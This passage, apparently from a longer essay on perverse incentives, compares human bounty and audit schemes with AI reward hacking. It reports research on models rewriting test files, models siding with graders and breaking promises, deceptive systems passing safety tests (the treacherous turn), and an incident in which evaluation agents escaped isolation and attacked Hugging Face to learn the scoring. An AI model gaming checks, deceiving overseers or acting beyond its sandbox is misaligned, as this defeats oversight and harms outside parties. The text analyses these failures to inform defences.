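The simplest remedy is to keep the reward below the cost of faking. In the village, any bounty under 6 does this. But the regulator has to know that cost, and it may fall as people get practice. Lowering the bounty could hardly have helped in Hanoi, because anyone who had caught a rat could cut off its tail and release it as easily as kill it. Requiring the whole rat would have stopped people from releasing tailless rats, but not from farming them. In the carbon schemes, the market set the price of a credit, so the regulator couldn't simply lower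 it.

Making it harder to fake results works only if it doesn't also make honest work harder. In Howrah, in Bengal, hunters had to bring cobras in alive, on a journey of several hours, and a breeder would have had to make the same trip. In the village, a bounty of 5 already produced no bred snakes, so if delivery added two hours per snake, the only effect would be to reduce the number of wild snakes from five to three.

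Another remedy is to cap what the scheme will pay for. If the village keeps its bounty of 10 but pays each villager for at most six snakes, he catches six wild ones and breeds none. The village gets the same benefit for 60 instead of 120. If the regulator was wrong and villagers can't breed snakes, the cap reduces the catch, because each villager would have caught ten without it. Schneider proposed a similar limit for HFC-23, a strict benchmark for how much waste a plant could count as normal. At Perm, a benchmark of 2% would have made the additional SF6 waste worthless. A plant could still make more of the main product to get more waste, so the amount of eligible output needs a limit too.

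A regulator can also audit the causes its model left out. Under Joint Implementation, an international committee could check projects, but the host country decided whether to involve it, and only 3% of credits came from projects with this oversight. Comparing waste with useful output at Perm would have revealed an eightfold jump.

Chile has tried audits with mixed results. Schools can exclude the scores of pupils with certified disabilities, and in 2011 officials found that about half the certificates broke the rules. They began validating certificates the next year, and exemptions fell. From 2005 to 2007 the testing authority also put a symbol beside a school's results if the absent pupils had worse grades than those who took the test. Officials told Bennett and colleagues that the authority dropped the symbol because head teachers complained that the weak pupils wouldn't have come anyway.

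The head teachers had a point, since weak pupils do miss more school. Bennett and colleagues estimate that a flat rule penalising attendance below 95%, like those in many American states, could punish about a third of schools for the kind of pupils they have. They suggest forecasting each school's attendance as if the test day were an ordinary day, then investigating schools that fall well short. By this method, about 20% of schools in their sample appeared to be acting strategically. A school that knew about the forecast could lower it by keeping weak pupils home on the preceding days too, but Chile pays vouchers according to daily attendance, so each of those days would cost the school money.

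## Sorting the failures of AI systems

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. A program called a grader scores the system's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. The score is the metric, and the goal is what the developers want the system to do. Reward hacking is the usual name for scoring highly in a way the developers did not intend.

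This looks like a cobra effect. The developer relies on the system to raise the score, much as the village relied on its villager to kill snakes, and the reward shapes what the system does next. But the cobra equation adds the metric to an existing goal, so it assumes an agent that had goals before the reward was offered, like the villager, who valued his time. It is much less clear what a language model values, if anything, before it is trained with rewards.

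### Is the model an agent?

On one view, the developer is the only agent. Training tries many variations of behaviour and keeps those that score well, so the developer does all the selecting and the model is only the result. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, describes early cases this way. Simple systems found a high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and training reinforced it. For example, a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. If this explanation is complete, the failure is regressional, extremal or causal, and neither adversarial subtype applies.

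In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that reward hacking by language models needs no hidden agenda, "only a loophole". This counts against classifying it as adversarial misalignment, but not as a cobra effect, since a cobra breeder openly wants the money.

The clearest case without an agent comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models to imitate its preferences. In some experiments, a language model wrote n answers and the proxy picked the best one. As n grew, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the language model never changed and so can't have been responding to an incentive. If d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, the change in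 gold score follows d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the proxy was judging answers unlike those it was trained on.

They left adversarial Goodhart out of their account because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They warned that this could change, and that their curves might then break down.

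A model could also start as a product of selection and become an agent later. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable criterion for when this has happened. It defines a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that the model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so a habit that happens to score well doesn't count. By this standard the boat is probably not an agent, but a model that would change its behaviour on learning that the grader wanted something else is at least close to one.

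### Tampering with the test

Countdown-Code is a small test environment in which a false pass always requires altering a file. The model has to combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. One file contains the puzzle and another contains the program that checks the answer, and the model can rewrite both. If the numbers are 2, 3 and 5 and the target is 16, the model can write (3 + 5) × 2. It can also change the target to 10 and write 2 + 3 + 5, or rewrite the checker so that any answer passes.

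The training reward depends on whether the check passes. Khalifa and colleagues separately record whether the answer solves the original puzzle, but don't use this result in the reward. An answer is a hack if it passes the check without solving the puzzle.

If the model counts as an agent, this is a normal cobra effect through metric manipulation. The developer rewards a pass, and the model passes by changing something the developer had treated as fixed.

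Reward alone often didn't produce hacking, and only two of the eight models trained directly on the puzzles learned to hack. The researchers then gave the others 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before training them by reward. About 1.2% of the examples, or roughly 190, contained hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers had followed common practice and kept every example that passed the check, including these. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, now hacked at a rate of 96%. When the researchers removed the bad examples and repeated the training, its rate stayed near zero. Some models didn't learn to hack even with the bad examples, so the loophole and the demonstrations don't fully explain the hacking.

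The researchers also tried penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An honest solution still earned 1, but a hack earned 1 − p, with p at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. When they then tested the model on ordinary programming problems, it hacked less the larger the penalty had been. On HumanEval, its hacking rate was 0.38 with the smallest penalty and 0.15 with the largest. On LeetCode problems, the rate fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The hacking rate is the share of solutions judged to be hacks by another AI model, among those that passed the visible tests.

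The model cheated differently on HumanEval, where it left the tests alone and copied the expected answers into its programs. A penalty for altering files therefore reduced a form of cheating that it did not cover, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than one trick.

Even with the largest penalty, a hack earned 0.25 and an honest failure earned nothing, so the model still had an incentive to hack on puzzles it couldn't solve.

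### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a score that ignored whether the answer was right. The score counted citations, legal jargon and words. Over the course of training it climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 test questions, the results were as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
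|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses that gave a readable yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Diagnostic score (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Accuracy fell because answers were missing. The model had not clearly become worse at law, although the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers.

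Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that not answering is the best response to such a score. But the proof assumes that a response can be equally long and ornate with or without an answer. Both versions would then earn the same score, so the model would have no reason to leave the answer out. The length limit probably explains the missing answers. Responses could not exceed 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the score rewarded length up to about 308 words and the instructions put the answer at the end, so the model may have run out of room before answering. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this from a learned reluctance to answer, and they trained only one model, once.

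The model came to favour long, ornate texts, for which a lawyerly style is weak evidence of legal competence. It didn't tamper with the scoring. This fits the non-causal cobra effect, with extreme cases dominating, if we treat possible responses as the states and the model as an agent. But the experiment doesn't require an agent. Gao and colleagues had already used answer length to illustrate extremal Goodhart, and had seen their own models write very long answers where short ones would have been better. The failure is probably better classified as extremal Goodhart, with the developer doing the selecting.

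The diagnostic score in the table was meant to warn of this kind of failure. But it used the same three features as the reward, with length dominating, so training pushed it close to its maximum and it no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones. A second check tested whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names in one sample passed, including five appearances of "Boxx v. Long", which looks more like a memorised pattern than a case the model had looked up.

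### The treacherous turn

Garrabrant used his 2017 variables to explain the treacherous turn as adversarial Goodhart. The true goal, V, is that the AI always does what people want. The proxy, U, is that it does what they want in the training cases, where it lacks the power to take over. W is the AI's own goal for the universe. The developer can observe only U and keeps the systems that do well on it. An AI that knows this will behave well during training so that it is kept and can later pursue W. High U then correlates with high W instead of high V.

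Suppose a developer has 100 candidate systems, and 10 of them are hiding goals that conflict with the developer's until they can act on them. The other 90 hide nothing but make mistakes, so only 72 of them pass the safety tests. The 10 deceptive systems work out what the tests require and all pass, which raises their share from 10% of the candidates to about 12% of the systems that pass. If a tougher test passes only 45 of the non-deceptive systems and still catches none of the deceptive ones, that share rises to about 18%.

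This is adversarial misalignment because the AI's aim, W, did not come from the reward. A high score is only a means to it.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models side with the grader against users or developers. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. If each copy follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is siding with the grader. Training the beliefs into the model, instead of stating them in the prompt, makes it less likely to recognise a test and act accordingly.

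The tendency to side with the grader grew over the training run. Comparisons that left the grader out, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate before it had seen any documents was close to 87%, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

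Reward hacking seems to accompany this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat by modifying test files. On one coding-style question, this version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results make it harder to describe such models as mere collections of habits, but they don't show which adversarial subtype applies. A model that values the grader's approval for its own sake would fit the cobra equation, while one that seeks approval to avoid being modified or to gain influence later would fit the treacherous turn. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of model follow the grader while it is monitoring them. The trend over training also comes from a single run,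 and most of the tasks were short.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in an evaluation of their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood.

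Each agent had to break into a target through one specified weakness. The evaluation's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. The agents found another way to get the right answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it, though OpenAI was not running such a check. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

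Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI model made these classifications, and METR did not have time to inspect them in detail.

Two of the three sorting questions are fairly easy to answer here. The agents were trying to break the link between the score and the ability it measured, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They were also trying to intervene, by changing or misleading the scoring process. Models like these seem capable of adversarial strategies.

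It is hard to tell whether OpenAI had changed the agents' goals. If training had taught them to pursue score, this was a normal cobra effect in which the reward came before the evaluation. Rogero supports this reading. Citing a talk by OpenAI staff, he writes that OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for over two months while continued training reinforced the behaviour. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

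If the agents had other aims and wanted a high score only as a means to them, the failure was adversarial misalignment. The best evidence for other aims is that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task so that the rest could learn from the result. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that. But several of these agents thought they were already disqualified and had little to lose. One researcher also said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so even the altruism may have come from a reward.

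A treacherous turn would also involve deceiving people. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding from humans, although the investigators could not rule out that they had missed stronger examples. On this evidence, a normal cobra effect is more likely, though the agents may also have wanted to help other agents.

Either way, the classification covers only the damage to OpenAI's measurement. The harm to Hugging Face is not a Goodhart effect, because Hugging Face was not selecting or rewarding anyone.

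### Choosing a remedy

If the developer's own selection caused the failure, the developer can improve the metric or optimize less hard. For the legal model, Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking for the answer first, rewarding length only up to what fits within the limit, and adding a reward for correct answers. That reward must be more than roughly 2 before a short correct answer can compete, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on style and the trained model's responses average about 1.0.

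For a normal cobra effect, the developer should protect whatever the agent could tamper with and make sure the agent gains nothing by tampering. In Countdown-Code, that means locking the test file, comparing the files before and after, and removing hacks from the worked examples. In the OpenAI evaluation, removing the impossible tasks would also have helped, because agents had no honest way to score on them.

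These defences have limits. Rogero finds that models often look for another hack when developers block one. Developers can watch for this by reading a model's written reasoning, but if they also train the model against what they find there, it may learn to hide its reasoning and keep hacking.

A better reward is not enough to prevent adversarial misalignment, because the agent will satisfy any reward as long as doing so serves its other aims. Penalties may even help the agent by revealing what the grader checks. Højmark and colleagues worry that alignment training could likewise teach a capable model what gets rewarded without changing its aims. Developers therefore need evidence about how the model behaves when it believes the grader rewards something else. Planted beliefs can provide this evidence, at least until models learn to detect them. Developers also need limits on what the model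 can do regardless of its aims, such as the isolation that failed in July.

When it is unclear which kind of failure has occurred, a developer could try convincing the model that nobody will score its work. If the model then stops cheating, the score was probably its goal. If it starts working toward something else, the score was probably a means to that end. But a model waiting for an opportunity to pursue another goal would have good reason to suspect a test and keep behaving well.
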